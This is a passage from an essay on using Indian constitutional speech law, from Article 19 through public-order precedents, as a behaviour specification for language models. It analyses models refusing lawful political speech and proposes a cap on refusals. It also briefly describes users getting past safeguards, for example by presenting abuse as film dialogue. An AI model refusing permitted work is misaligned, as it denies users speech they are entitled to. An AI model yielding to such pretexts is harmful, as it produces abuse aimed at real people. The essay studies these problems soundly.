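# Using National Constitutional Speech Law as a Specification for Language Model Behaviour: The Indian Case

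## Behaviour specifications and the structure of Indian speech law

A behaviour specification is a written statement of how a language model should respond to its users. Developers train models on these documents, include them in a model's input while it runs, and use them to judge its answers. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Many of the questions a specification must settle concern speech, such as which insults a model may write or what help it gives with politics. Indian courts have worked on similar questions since the Constitution took effect in 1950, and have built a large body of doctrine (the tests and principles that judges develop case by case) on what people may say about religion, other communities and the government. Indian groups are now building national models, meaning language models made within a country for its own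 languages, institutions and public. Could this doctrine serve as the specification for such a model, as a company's policy does for ChatGPT?

OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 forbade content designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups, but allowed a persuasive speech for a general audience (OpenAI, 2025). The rule barred models from helping a user who asks how to turn Indian voters against the current government, a request almost identical to an example in the Model Spec. OpenAI placed the rule at "root", the highest of five levels of authority, so neither the user nor a business building on the model could switch it off.

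An Indian judge would treat advice on winning voters away from a government as political speech, which the state may restrict only through a law that serves one of eight purposes listed in the Constitution. Preventing manipulation of opinion is not one of them. The Representation of the People Act 1951 does forbid some targeted appeals by making it a corrupt practice for a candidate to seek votes on grounds of religion, caste or language. In *Abhiram Singh v. C.D. Commachen* (2017), the Supreme Court extended that ban to appeals based on the voter's identity as well as the candidate's. But the Act probably does not cover a private citizen's request for help persuading "Indian voters", a group of more than 960 million people in 2024.

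Another clause in OpenAI's document requires the model to operate within applicable law, including local law for local deployments, and to tell the user when a legal requirement has removed something from an answer. National law, including India's, can therefore add restrictions, but it cannot loosen a root-level refusal, because OpenAI ruled out any localisation, legal compliance aside, that overrides more than the lowest level of guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new edition, published on 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around five values. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking of authority essentially unchanged, with more emphasis at the top level on not violating applicable laws.

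### How a specification reaches a model

OpenAI writes its specification mainly for human readers. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff, users and policymakers need a text they can debate, and a way to tell whether an odd answer is a fault or intended. The specification describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, but not how training produces it. Its rules come with short examples, usually a borderline request with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. It also describes behaviour OpenAI is aiming for up to three months ahead, so a current model can fall short of it. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) with the model as its primary audience, and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be.

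The simplest way to apply a written specification to a model is to put it in the system prompt, the text that the operator places ahead of every conversation. An operator can rewrite it in an afternoon, which would suit law that changes with court rulings. The difficulty is length, because the model has to process the whole text each time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic's constitution runs to more than 35,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. A user had earlier got Opus 4.5 to produce a document of this kind that was not in its system prompt, because the model had learned the text in training.

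In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method for training principles into a model. The model drafts an answer to a provocative request. Engineers then prompt it to criticise the draft against a principle from a written list and rewrite it, and they train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace human ratings as the training signal. Anthropic's 2026 constitution still has a similar role. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Researchers have since tried legal texts in place of company-written principles, in an experiment called Statutory AI.

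OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trains a model to reason over the rules before it answers. Engineers show a model the relevant rules and collect examples in which it works out which ones apply and then responds. A second model grades these examples against the rules. The engineers then remove the rules from the prompts and train on the resulting examples, so the model has to recall the rules unaided. Of all the methods, this looks most like what a lawyer does with a statute, and it seems the natural candidate for doctrine that consists more of tests than of flat prohibitions. OpenAI itself considers it an incomplete solution, because a model can produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons.

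A filter is a program, separate from the model, that scores requests or answers against a description of forbidden content and blocks those that score too high. An operator can add or replace a filter without retraining the model, which makes filters the easiest measure for a government to demand. But a filter usually has little more than the text to judge by, while Indian speech offences often depend on who spoke, to whom, and with what intention.

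The record of all these methods is mixed. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note that models still produce false or biased content and yield to users who try to defeat their safeguards. They object just as much to companies setting most of the rules with little public input. They propose legal alignment, which draws rules and methods of reasoning from law, because they hold that legislatures and courts have a public legitimacy that companies lack. To handle differences between countries, they suggest a regularly updated collection of each jurisdiction's law that a model could consult while answering. This would help when a court overrules a precedent, because a model that learned the law in training will keep applying the old precedent until someone retrains it.

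OpenAI compares its arrangement for specifying model behaviour to a written constitution supplemented by case law, since no general text can cover every case. The structure of India's constitution and its 75 years of case law determines what a model would have to learn.

### Article 19 and the layers beneath it

Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution gives all citizens the right to freedom of speech and expression. The Supreme Court has long read it to include a right to receive information, which matters for chatbots because their users are mostly readers. Article 19(2) allows the state to impose "reasonable restrictions" by law on eight grounds: public order, the security of the state, India's sovereignty and integrity, defamation, contempt of court, incitement to an offence, decency or morality, and friendly relations with foreign states. Parliament added to the list in 1951 and 1963. A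 specification that cited Article 19(2) instead of listing the grounds would change with any later amendment.

To survive in court, a restriction on speech must first rest on a law. In *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* (1986), a school had expelled three Jehovah's Witness children who stood respectfully for the national anthem but would not sing it. The state relied on circulars from its education department. The Court held that departmental instructions without statutory backing were not "law" and could not limit the children's freedom of expression. The same reasoning applies to a ministry that tries to shape a chatbot's answers by letter, without statutory backing.

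The law must also serve one of the eight grounds. A five-judge bench confirmed in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023) that the list is exhaustive, so a law cannot be justified by the public good in general. For public order, the Court also applies the proximity test, which requires a close link between the words and the feared disorder.

Finally, the restriction must be reasonable. In *State of Madras v. V.G. Row* (1952) the Court told judges to weigh the nature of the right, the purpose of the restriction, the urgency of the evil and the conditions of the time, and to ask whether the measure was out of proportion. That left a great deal to the individual judge. Since *Modern Dental College v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (2016) the Court has had a more orderly version, the proportionality test, which The Legal Quorum's *Case Summary* of a later ruling sets out as four questions.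 Suppose Parliament turned OpenAI's ban on targeted political persuasion into a statute, and suppose the government managed to tie it to a listed ground. A court would then ask:

1. Does the restriction pursue a legitimate goal? Protecting elections from manipulation would very likely pass.
2. Is the restriction a suitable means to that goal? The government would have to show that stopping tailored messages reduces manipulation, which is plausible if the tailoring is what deceives people.
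3. Is it the least restrictive means available? This is where the statute would struggle. A ban on fabricated quotations or on impersonating officials would catch much of the harm and leave honest persuasion alone.
4. Does the benefit to the public outweigh the harm to the right? The harm here falls on criticism of a sitting government, which courts tend to value highly.

The later ruling, the electoral bonds case *Association for Democratic Reforms v. Union of India* (2024), shows how much room the four questions leave for interpretation. The government had created a scheme for anonymous donations to political parties, with the stated aim of curbing black money. Five judges unanimously struck it down for violating the voter's right to information. On The Legal Quorum's reading, the scheme failed the third and fourth questions.

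But the donors' right to privacy was also at stake. The Chief Justice held that the ordinary proportionality test was insufficient when two rights conflict. He replaced it with what the Supreme Court Observer's *RTI, privacy, proportionality, empirical evidence and AI transcripts* calls double proportionality, which examines the measure from the perspective of each right. A milder option was available, which was to protect the privacy of donors who give less than 20,000 rupees because, as the Supreme Court Observer explains the reasoning, such sums are unlikely to influence decisions. Justice Sanjiv Khanna reached the same result differently. According to Law and Other Things' *Evaluating the Electoral Bonds Judgment*, he found that the scheme did not engage the donors' privacy at all, so he applied the ordinary test once. An instruction to "apply proportionality" would not specify which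 judge's approach a model should follow. The model would also need facts about the alternatives, which a chatbot rarely has during a conversation.

Speech offences are created by statute rather than by Article 19 itself. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the colonial Penal Code in July 2024, punishes promoting enmity between groups (section 196) and deliberately and maliciously outraging religious feelings (section 299), among other kinds of speech. The Information Technology Act 2000 covers online content and gives the government power to block it. Below the statutes are rules that the executive writes under them, chiefly the IT Rules of 2021 for online platforms, and below the rules are advisories. In her chapter for Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), Sangeeta Mahapatra observed that India had no dedicated AI law in October 2025. The government was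 fitting generative AI into this existing mix of laws, rules and advisories, which she warned can encourage platforms to remove lawful speech.

"Follow Indian law" could therefore mean quite different specifications. Ministers control the lower layers, which are the most detailed and the quickest to change, while judges mostly control the upper layer, which is vague and slow to change. The written statute is also an unreliable guide to the law in force. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which punished "grossly offensive" messages, yet police went on registering cases under it for years. A model that learned the law from police practice would have treated section 66A as still valid.

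### Which ruling counts

Anyone turning the case law into a specification would have to rank conflicting rulings. Under Article 141 of the Constitution, the law declared by the Supreme Court binds every other court in India. A High Court's ruling binds the lower courts in its own territory but is only persuasive elsewhere, so a question settled by the Bombay High Court can still be open in the Madras High Court.

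The authority of a Supreme Court decision depends on how many judges sat on the bench. Two or three judges hear most cases, but a substantial question about the meaning of the Constitution requires a "Constitution Bench" of at least five. A larger bench's decisions bind smaller benches, and a bench that disagrees with an earlier one of equal size must refer the matter to a larger bench. The size of the majority does not affect this ranking. In *Trimurthi Fragrances v. Government of NCT of Delhi* (2022), the Court explained that a seven-judge decision by four votes to three outranks a unanimous decision by five judges. Only the reasoning necessary to the result is binding, which excludes many frequently quoted passages.

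An engineer could capture much of this structure by labelling every ruling with its court, date and bench and telling the model to prefer the higher rank, but that rule would misstate the law on advertising. In *Hamdard Dawakhana v. Union of India* (1959), a Constitution Bench upheld a ban on advertisements for supposed magical remedies, reasoning that such advertising lay outside the freedom of speech because it contributed nothing to the exchange of ideas. In *Tata Press v. Mahanagar Telephone Nigam* (1995), a smaller bench held that Article 19(1)(a) does protect commercial speech, and confined the older case to advertisements for prohibited drugs. Lawyers now generally start from *Tata Press*. A model that ranked by bench size alone would start from *Hamdard Dawakhana* and treat advertising as much less protected than Indian courts now do.

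### Autonomy and value

The two advertising cases also reflect different views of why speech deserves protection, both of which scholars trace to the Constitution's first years. One is based on the listener's autonomy: adults can hear an argument and decide for themselves, so the state should step in only when speech leaves no time for that. In 1960 the Court ruled for Ram Manohar Lohia, a socialist politician prosecuted for urging people not to pay a tax he thought unjust, because the government could not show a close connection between his words and public disorder. In *Shreya Singhal* the Court distinguished advocacy, which the Constitution protects even when it is unpopular, from incitement, which the state may punish.

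The other strand, which scholars call perfectionist, lets the state weigh the value of speech, subject to review by judges. *Hamdard Dawakhana* belongs here, as does much of obscenity law, which permits a work with real literary merit but condemns a similar one without it. The clearest example is *Union of India v. Motion Picture Association* (1999). The government required cinemas to show short educational films before the main feature, and the owners objected to carrying speech they had not chosen. The Court upheld the requirement because informative films help citizens make decisions, especially where many people cannot read. It added that compelling the owners to show propaganda might have been unconstitutional, a distinction that requires someone to decide which films are propaganda.

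Hate speech fits neither strand neatly. Courts can restrict it because it damages the equality of the people it attacks, without having to call the speech worthless.

The strands conflicted directly over a 2023 amendment to the IT Rules. It provided for a government unit to flag "fake, false or misleading" content about the central government's business, and platforms that kept flagged posts up risked losing their protection from liability for what users write. The government argued from the value of speech, saying that false speech had no constitutional worth and that voters had a right to accurate information. Opponents answered that falsehood is not among the eight permitted grounds for restricting speech, and that the rule in effect made the executive the judge of truth about itself. Two judges of the Bombay High Court split in January 2024. A third sided with the challengers that September,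 and the court struck the amendment down.

A model trained on the autonomy cases would help the user who wants to turn Indian voters against their government, stopping at incitement, and would leave the voters to judge the campaign. A model trained on the value cases would first have to decide whether the campaign informs people or misleads them, and might refuse on that basis. Bench size gives no reason to prefer either line of cases, since Constitution Benches decided both Lohia's case and *Hamdard Dawakhana*, about a month apart.

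## Turning limits on the state into rules for a model

The autonomy cases and the value cases differ on when a government may restrict speech, but both concern governments. A company whose chatbot declines to write a campaign speech is not making law, so Article 19(2) does not apply to it directly. Anyone who uses the doctrine as a behaviour specification must convert limits on the state into instructions for a model, and the result depends heavily on how they do it.

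### The case for using law

The main argument for using constitutional speech law is that the alternative is a specification written by a company, which users have less power to challenge. Shreya Singhal was a student when she challenged section 66A of the Information Technology Act. She could make the government defend the section in open court, and when she won, the judges published their reasons. A user who dislikes a clause in OpenAI's Model Spec can send the company feedback. Law is also more detailed than most specifications. Kolt and colleagues point out that courts have had to settle real disputes over what legal words mean, whereas a model is given a principle such as "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios.

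Research on legal alignment can be divided into three pathways. The first uses the content of law as the standard, so a model marketing a product avoids fraud as a human seller must, even if fraud law does not apply to models. The second borrows lawyers' methods for reading unclear rules, such as comparing precedents or asking what a rule is for. The third copies legal relationships, so an AI assistant might owe its user the loyalty that a trustee owes a beneficiary.

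*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of compliance with legal content for AI agents. It defines these agents as systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Such agents could commit crimes unless someone designs them not to. O'Keefe's earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defined a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with a defined set of laws, interprets them by legal methods, and assumes that they apply to it as they would to a human. A critic objected that an AI trained on human preferences would follow any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe replied in the discussion of that essay that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it, and that nobody was proposing to include every law. Including only some laws makes the proposal more workable, but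 somebody has to choose which ones, and this gives developers back some of the power that law was supposed to take from them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that models already do something close to a judge's job. A judge starts with the rules, looks at how earlier courts applied them, and turns to values such as justice or good policy if several readings remain possible. A model answers a new prompt from patterns in its training data, and alignment researchers add principles to choose among the plausible answers. The comparison is a little generous to models, because training data only makes some answers likelier than others, whereas precedent binds an Indian judge even when she disagrees with it. The judge also hears both sides, and a higher court can reverse her. Still, India is a common-law country whose speech law consists largely of rules worked out through cases,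 the kind of material Caputo wants alignment researchers to use.

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, focuses more on who writes the rules than on existing law. He objects that Anthropic wrote its constitution for humanity in general, so it lacks the backing of any actual political community. He proposes instead an AI constitution for each jurisdiction, binding on private as well as public models. The public would learn about the technology and submit proposals, a small group would draft the text out of public view, and the public or an elected body would then ratify it. Because nobody can retrain a deployed model after every dispute, he also suggests a growing collection of "AI case law". For instance, a decision that a lending system had discriminated against minority neighbourhoods would become an example for training later models, which could also cite it when explaining their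 own decisions.

Abiri calls this a thought experiment, and it assumes that Constitutional AI works as its developers say. India could skip some of his steps, since it already has a constitution, a political community that argues about it, and decades of cases. But his argument depends on citizens deliberating about AI in particular, and the people who drafted Article 19 did not. India's speech offences also don't have an especially democratic history. Colonial governments wrote most of them, and Parliament re-enacted them in December 2023 while more than 140 opposition members were suspended.

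### Three ways to translate a limit on the state

Article 19(2) poses a difficulty even for someone who accepts all of these arguments. It permits laws that restrict speech on eight grounds, but it does not itself forbid any speech or guide a speaker on what to say. One of the grounds is friendly relations with foreign states, so Parliament may pass a law against speech that damages them. In 2023 the Supreme Court listed 23 Penal Code provisions that restrict speech, and none of them rested on that ground. A model that refused to attack a friendly foreign government because the Constitution mentions friendly relations would be enforcing a ban that the Penal Code did not contain. Meta's Oversight Board has faced a parallel dispute over applying human rights law written for states to a private platform.

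There are at least three ways to get from the doctrine to a specification:

- **A cap on refusals.** The model may refuse only what a valid law forbids. This treats the developer as the courts treat the state, and makes it justify each refusal.
- **A statutory list.** The model refuses whatever the speech offences cover. The developer can add further refusals of its own.
- **Judicial reasoning.** The model works through a hard request as a judge would, from the precedents and the purpose of the rule.

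Suppose a user pastes in a newspaper report that a state minister's relatives won several road contracts, and asks for a social media post saying that the minister took bribes. Section 356 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita makes defamation a crime, and the Supreme Court upheld the earlier Penal Code version of the offence in *Subramanian Swamy v. Union of India* (2016). The offence covers an accusation that the writer has reason to believe will harm someone's reputation. Truth is a defence only if publication serves the public good, and the accused has to prove both.

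Under a cap, the model writes the post. The accusation may be true, and the user may know more than the newspaper printed. Since the model cannot establish that the post would be unlawful, it has no grounds to refuse.

A model that applies a statutory list refuses to help with an accusation of bribery against a minister. The accusation plainly harms the minister's reputation, and nothing in the conversation proves that it is true or establishes any other defence.

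A model that reasons like a judge might start from *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994), in which the Court held that officials cannot recover damages for false statements about their official conduct if the publisher reasonably verified the facts. The newspaper report supports the claim about the contracts but not the claim about bribes. So the model writes a post that sets out the contracts and demands an explanation from the minister, and tells the user why it left out the bribery claim. This is probably the most useful of the three answers, but also the least predictable. *Rajagopal* concerned civil damages, while section 356 creates a criminal offence, so another run of the same model could conclude that it should refuse. Researchers have begun to test how reliably models apply legal texts.

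The cap and the list differ here mainly in what the model does when it lacks facts, which in a chat is nearly always. As general policies, the list sets a minimum on what the model must refuse, while the cap sets a maximum on what it may refuse. The list therefore fits Kolt and colleagues' description of legal alignment as a lower bound on good behaviour. The cap is the only one of the three aimed directly at over-refusal. Among Kolt and colleagues' pathways, it comes closest to copying a legal relationship, with the developer in the place of the state and the user in the place of the citizen.

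Another problem with the list is that legislators do not expect perfect enforcement. A prosecution for defamation normally needs a complaint by or on behalf of the person defamed, and many politicians ignore what people post about them. A model that refused every post within the wording of section 356 would apply it far more thoroughly than any court does. Kolt and colleagues raise this worry about law in general, giving the example of a self-driving car that will not break the speed limit in a medical emergency. Lists also go out of date. The Court's table of January 2023 included sedition, although the Court had suspended use of that offence the previous May, and the Penal Code itself is no longer in force.

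### A speaker without intent

The religious insult offence requires malice, and defamation requires at least a reason to believe that a reputation will suffer. Kolt and colleagues concede that concepts like intent do not transfer easily to AI systems. If a model cannot intend anything, on a literal reading it can never commit the religious insult offence, and a specification based on that offence would never require a refusal. An engineer could delete the intent requirement, but the rule would then be far too broad, covering offensive sentences in a history lesson or a novel, which the malice requirement is meant to protect.

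O'Keefe assumes that laws apply to an AI as they would to a human, but someone still has to decide what a human in the model's position would have intended. For chatbots, it is better to consider the user's purpose. The person who publishes the draft is the one who may commit an offence, and the model is closer to a speechwriter, so it must judge whether the user has an unlawful purpose. A short prompt seldom reveals one, so the model needs a default. Criminal courts presume innocence, and a specification could similarly tell the model to assume a lawful purpose unless the conversation suggests otherwise.

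Users will exploit that default. Someone who wants abuse about a neighbour's religion can say it is dialogue for a film. A court can test that claim against witness testimony and the defendant's past conduct, but a model usually has only the user's word and perhaps some earlier messages.

The reply works less well for agents, which are the main concern of the law-following literature. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still give a form of agentic AI as the first meaning of "law-following AI". If an agent runs a campaign's social media account and writes a post that nobody reviews, it may be that no human intended the post. O'Keefe (2025) proposes treating agents as "legal actors". Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes this status as allowing agents to bear legal duties without the full rights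 of a legal person. The agent would then have a duty not to commit the offence, but it would still be unclear what malice means in an agent. Parliament or the courts would have to supply a substitute, perhaps based on what the agent's information showed about the likely effect of the post.

### Whose freedom, and against whom

Article 19(1)(a) of the Indian Constitution protects citizens' freedom of speech. Neither a model nor OpenAI is a citizen, so ChatGPT cannot claim that freedom for itself. A refusal affects the user, who wants to say something, and the people who would have read it. When the user asks a question, the user is also a listener, whose right to receive information is at stake.

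In a 2005 case about loudspeakers, the Supreme Court held that nobody may force others to listen. This gives a model little reason to refuse in a private chat, where the user asked for the text, but a stronger reason not to post the same message a thousand times when acting as an agent.

If the government itself runs the model, the cap is close to existing law. The Life Insurance Corporation, a state body, used its in-house magazine to answer a critical study by Manubhai Shah, then refused to print his rejoinder there. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the refusal violated his freedom of speech. A ministry's chatbot that wrote arguments for a government scheme but refused to write arguments against it would be in a similar position to the magazine.

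The important case for private developers is the Supreme Court of India's *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh and Others* (2023). A minister in Uttar Pradesh had called a gang rape in the state a political conspiracy, and a minister in Kerala had made derogatory remarks about women. The petitioners asked the Court to respond to such statements. A bench of five judges considered five constitutional questions, two of which are relevant to a specification for a model.

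The Leaflet's *No grounds outside Article 19(2) can be availed to restrict free speech* reports that the judges unanimously held the grounds in Article 19(2) to be exhaustive. Justice Ramasubramanian's opinion added that courts, like ministers, cannot create new restrictions, even by invoking another fundamental right. A model that reasons like an Indian judge must therefore base each refusal on a law, and cannot simply declare that someone's dignity outweighs the user's freedom.

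The Court then held, by four votes to one, that people can enforce rights under Article 19 and Article 21 (the right to life and personal liberty) against private parties. Taken at face value, the ruling lets an Indian user go to court over a chatbot's refusal, and makes the cap a legal duty for developers rather than a design choice.

One sentence is weak support for this, and the reasoning behind that sentence is thin. The majority surveyed foreign law at length, including the South African Constitution, under which a right binds private parties only as far as the nature of the right and of the duty allows. It did not adopt a comparable test for India. The Indian cases it collected deal mostly with matters such as child labour, pollution and sexual harassment at work, and its list of rights that obviously bind private parties does not include Article 19. Nidhi Sharma, a constitutional law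 scholar at Jindal Global Law School, describes the earlier enforcement of fundamental rights against private parties as sporadic. Law and Other Things' *Restricting Free Speech* argues that the judgment created more confusion than it resolved.

*Kaushal Kishor* also raises a problem of precedent, because one five-judge bench cannot overrule another. The lawyer whom the Court appointed to assist it reminded the judges that a five-judge bench in *P.D. Shamdasani v. Central Bank of India* (1951) had held Article 19 inapplicable against private persons. Guru Legal's *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* lists Justice Nagarathna as the dissenter, who would have left most disputes between private parties to statutes and ordinary law.

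An ambitious lawyer could still use the ruling to argue for fewer refusals. The majority quoted an older opinion that relied on *Marsh v. Alabama*, an American case in which a corporation that owned a whole town had to respect constitutional freedoms on its streets. If most people in a country came to draft their letters and speeches with two or three models, comparing the developers to that corporation would not be absurd. People who want more refusals could also use the ruling. Someone humiliated by a model's output might claim a violation of dignity under Article 21, and the developer would reply that the Court held that other rights cannot add to the restrictions on speech.

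For now, a private developer that refuses more than Indian law requires is probably not breaking any constitutional rule. If a ministry demanded those extra refusals, the user would have a much stronger case.

### Lawful speech and bad answers

A strict cap would also force a model to give some harmful answers. Kolt and colleagues note that the law does not address many morally important questions. For example, a detailed reply about lethal doses to a user who sounds desperate might not break any Indian speech law, but no responsible developer would require a model to write it.

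The cap therefore needs a limited scope. It could govern political, religious and artistic expression and social criticism, where Indian courts have done most of their work on free speech, and leave medical and security risks to other rules. People would argue about the boundary, since a pamphlet against compulsory vaccination, for example, is about both medicine and politics. But those arguments seem more manageable than applying a single standard to everything a chatbot does. It is harder to decide whether a model should follow an unjust law, especially once a government controls the model.

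A cap also restricts only refusals. The model can write the pamphlet and still tell the user that a claim in it is false, suggest a stronger argument, or say that it disagrees. At some point such additions amount to a refusal, and anyone who tests a model against the cap would have to check for that. The post about the minister's road contracts is a borderline example, since the user asked for an accusation of bribery and received something milder.

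Judges sometimes describe good speech as well as lawful speech, so their judgments are a possible source of the missing standards. In *Nipun Malhotra v. Sony Pictures Films India* (2024), the petitioner objected to the film *Aankh Micholi*, a comedy about a family that hides its members' disabilities while arranging a marriage. One joke calls a character with a speech impairment a "soundproof system". The Supreme Court gave him no relief, but it wrote extensive guidance on how filmmakers should portray disabled people and criticised words such as "victim" and "unfortunate".

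Anmol Jain's *Jurisprudence of Convenience* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) shows how hard it is to extract a rule from *Nipun Malhotra*. In paragraph 70 the Court wrote that creative freedom "cannot include the freedom to lampoon, stereotype, misrepresent or disparage those already marginalized". Three paragraphs later it acknowledged that Article 19(2) is exhaustive, and then said that a film whose overall message justifies disparaging language faces no restrictions beyond those in that clause. Jain argues that paragraph 70 is not binding, because the Court would not have needed to discuss the standard for restricting such speech if the speech had no constitutional protection at all. His position is also supported by the rule that larger benches outrank smaller ones, since two judges decided *Nipun Malhotra* and five decided *Kaushal Kishor*.

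Jain also compares the ruling with *Indibily Creative v. Government of West Bengal* (2019), in which the same judge defended a satirical film that the police had pulled from cinemas. There the judge stressed self-expression and quoted the philosophers John Stuart Mill and Ronald Dworkin with approval. In *Nipun Malhotra* the judge rejected their arguments and stressed democracy and social harm. Jain attributes the change to the target of the speech, since the 2019 film mocked the political and social elite. He worries that judges are choosing whichever value suits the case. A model that learned from both opinions could also choose between these values inconsistently.

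Someone who compiled a specification from Indian judgments could easily get this wrong. Paragraph 70 is short, general and confidently worded, which is what an engineer looks for when drafting a principle for Constitutional AI. A model trained on it would refuse to write a scene in which cruel relatives mock a man's stammer, even in a film that takes his side. The passages that would permit the scene are longer and full of qualifications. Labelling each passage as binding or advisory would help, but lawyers disagree about the labels. Caputo warns that even the rule in a precedent is hard to separate from the facts that illustrate it.

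One could keep the guidance as a style default. When asked to describe a disabled character, the model would avoid "victim" and "unfortunate" unless the user wanted them. This default would have the lowest level of authority in OpenAI's ranking, which users can override, and it would never justify a refusal.

Abhay Oka, a retired Supreme Court judge, would prefer judges not to give such advice. As Joshi reported in *It is not courts' function to preach what protestors should say*, Oka said in a lecture on 1 August 2026 that a court should not "preach or teach" petitioners what to say. It need only decide whether there is an offence and whether someone has violated the freedom of speech. An engineer who followed his view would remove the guidance before training and take the model's standards of tact from another document.

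## Public order: how close speech must be to disorder

Public order is the ground in Article 19(2) that matters most for protest and political criticism. It covers only disturbances to the life of a community, so not every breach of the law counts. The Supreme Court has spent 75 years working out how close speech must come to such a disturbance before the state can punish it. The answer determines which leaflets, slogans and posts a model bound by Indian law should help to write.

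### From two censored magazines to the proximity test

The 1950 Constitution did not at first list public order as a reason to restrict speech. It allowed laws against speech that undermined the security of the state, a more serious matter. Madras nonetheless used a public order statute to ban *CrossRoads*, a magazine close to the Communist Party, and the Delhi authorities ordered the *Organiser*, the weekly of the Hindu nationalist RSS, to submit certain material for approval before printing it. According to Burra's *Civil liberties in the early constitution*, *CrossRoads* had angered the censors with articles on an uprising in Telangana and on the shooting of Communist prisoners in Salem jail. The *Organiser* had written about riots in East Pakistan.

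The Supreme Court ruled for both magazines on 26 May 1950, in *Romesh Thappar v. State of Madras* and *Brij Bhushan v. State of Delhi*. It reasoned that a law protecting public order also reaches small disturbances that pose no danger to the state, so these statutes went further than the Constitution allowed. High courts then used the same reasoning against other laws, including the sedition offence. Parliament responded in 1951 with the First Amendment, which added public order, friendly relations with foreign states and incitement to an offence to the grounds for restricting speech, and required restrictions to be reasonable. A specification based on the 1950 rulings would have been out of date within about a year.

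The amendment left open how closely speech must be connected to disorder. That question reached the Court through a dispute over irrigation rates, which Uttar Pradesh raised in 1954. According to the Allahabad High Court's judgment in *Ram Manohar Lohia vs The Supdt., Central Prison, Fatehgarh* (1954), Lohia addressed two public meetings on 4 July and urged farmers not to pay the increase. Police arrested him that night and charged him under a 1932 statute that the colonial government had passed against the Congress Party's campaigns of non-payment. Section 3 made it a crime to instigate anyone, even by implication, to withhold or delay a payment due to the government, a local authority or a landlord.

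In *The Superintendent, Central Prison, Fatehgarh vs. Ram Manohar Lohia* (1960), five judges of the Supreme Court of India struck down Section 3. They defined public order as public peace, safety and tranquillity, and held that a restriction must have a proximate connection with it, not a remote or hypothetical one. Section 3 failed this test because it covered even a lawyer who advised a client to hold back a disputed sum until a court had ruled. The Court rejected the argument that one person's call not to pay could eventually lead to a revolution, dismissing the danger as imaginary. It also rejected the claim that urging people to break a bad law is always a breach of public order.

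The ruling gives less guidance on particular speeches than its fame suggests, because the judges examined the statute and did not ask what Lohia's audiences were likely to do. Uttar Pradesh had appealed to find out whether the section was valid, and did not want to pursue him further. The case establishes that a state cannot ban every call for non-payment, but it does not settle whether it could punish a call made in front of a burning canal office.

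### Tendencies, circles and sparks

Two years later another bench of five used looser language. Kedar Nath Singh, a member of a small communist party, had told a meeting in Bihar that intelligence officers were dogs and Congress politicians were thugs, and that a revolution would reduce the country's rulers to ashes. The sedition offence, as written, punished anyone who brought the government into hatred or contempt. In *Kedar Nath Singh v. State of Bihar* (1962) the Court kept the offence constitutional by limiting it to words that incite violence or have the intention or tendency to create public disorder. Harsh criticism of a government remained lawful, but the Court upheld Singh's conviction.

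A tendency is a much weaker link than a proximate connection. A model that refused to write words with a tendency to cause disorder would refuse to write Singh's speech and probably much ordinary election rhetoric. Both benches had five judges, so neither ruling outranks the other. Later courts have mostly moved towards the stricter proximate-connection test while still citing *Kedar Nath Singh*.

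Lohia was again the petitioner in the Supreme Court of India's *Dr. Ram Manohar Lohia vs State Of Bihar And Others* (1965, usually cited by its 1966 law report). The district magistrate of Patna had detained him under emergency rules to protect "law and order", but the rules allowed detention to protect "public order". A majority held that the two are different and that the detention was therefore illegal.

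Justice Hidayatullah explained the difference using three concentric circles, an image that the Centre for Communication Governance's *Indian Case Law* calls famous. Law and order is the largest circle, public order lies inside it, and the security of the state is the smallest. When two drunk men fight, they disturb law and order. If they belong to rival religious communities and one of them tries to rouse his own side, public order may be at risk.

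A model that refused to help with anything illegal would ignore the difference between the outer two circles. Suppose villagers plan to sit in front of a contractor's gate and ask the model for a poster about it. The sit-in may be trespass, but the rest of the village could carry on as usual, so public order is no reason to refuse. The model would still have to consider any law against incitement to an offence.

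*S. Rangarajan v. P. Jagjivan Ram* (1989) concerned *Ore Oru Gramathile*, a Tamil film that criticised the reservation of government jobs and college places by caste. Opponents of the film threatened violence, and the Madras High Court revoked its certificate. The Supreme Court restored the certificate. It held that, to justify a restriction, the danger must not be far-fetched and the expression must be as closely tied to the feared action as a "spark in a powder keg". The judges added that suppressing a film because of threats would be a surrender to intimidation, and that the state had a duty to prevent the violence.

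The line that *Shreya Singhal* (2015) drew between advocacy and incitement also leaves discussion on the protected side. Section 66A failed as a public order measure because it required no link to disorder and treated a message to one person like a message to millions. (The Court did uphold the government's power to block websites.)

In a rule about public order, "incitement" has to mean incitement to violence or disorder, and the rule should explain this to the model. The Allahabad High Court wrote that Lohia "incited" farmers not to pay, and in the everyday sense he did. A model that matched words to categories would therefore classify his speech as punishable, although he won his case.

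### The strong-minded reader

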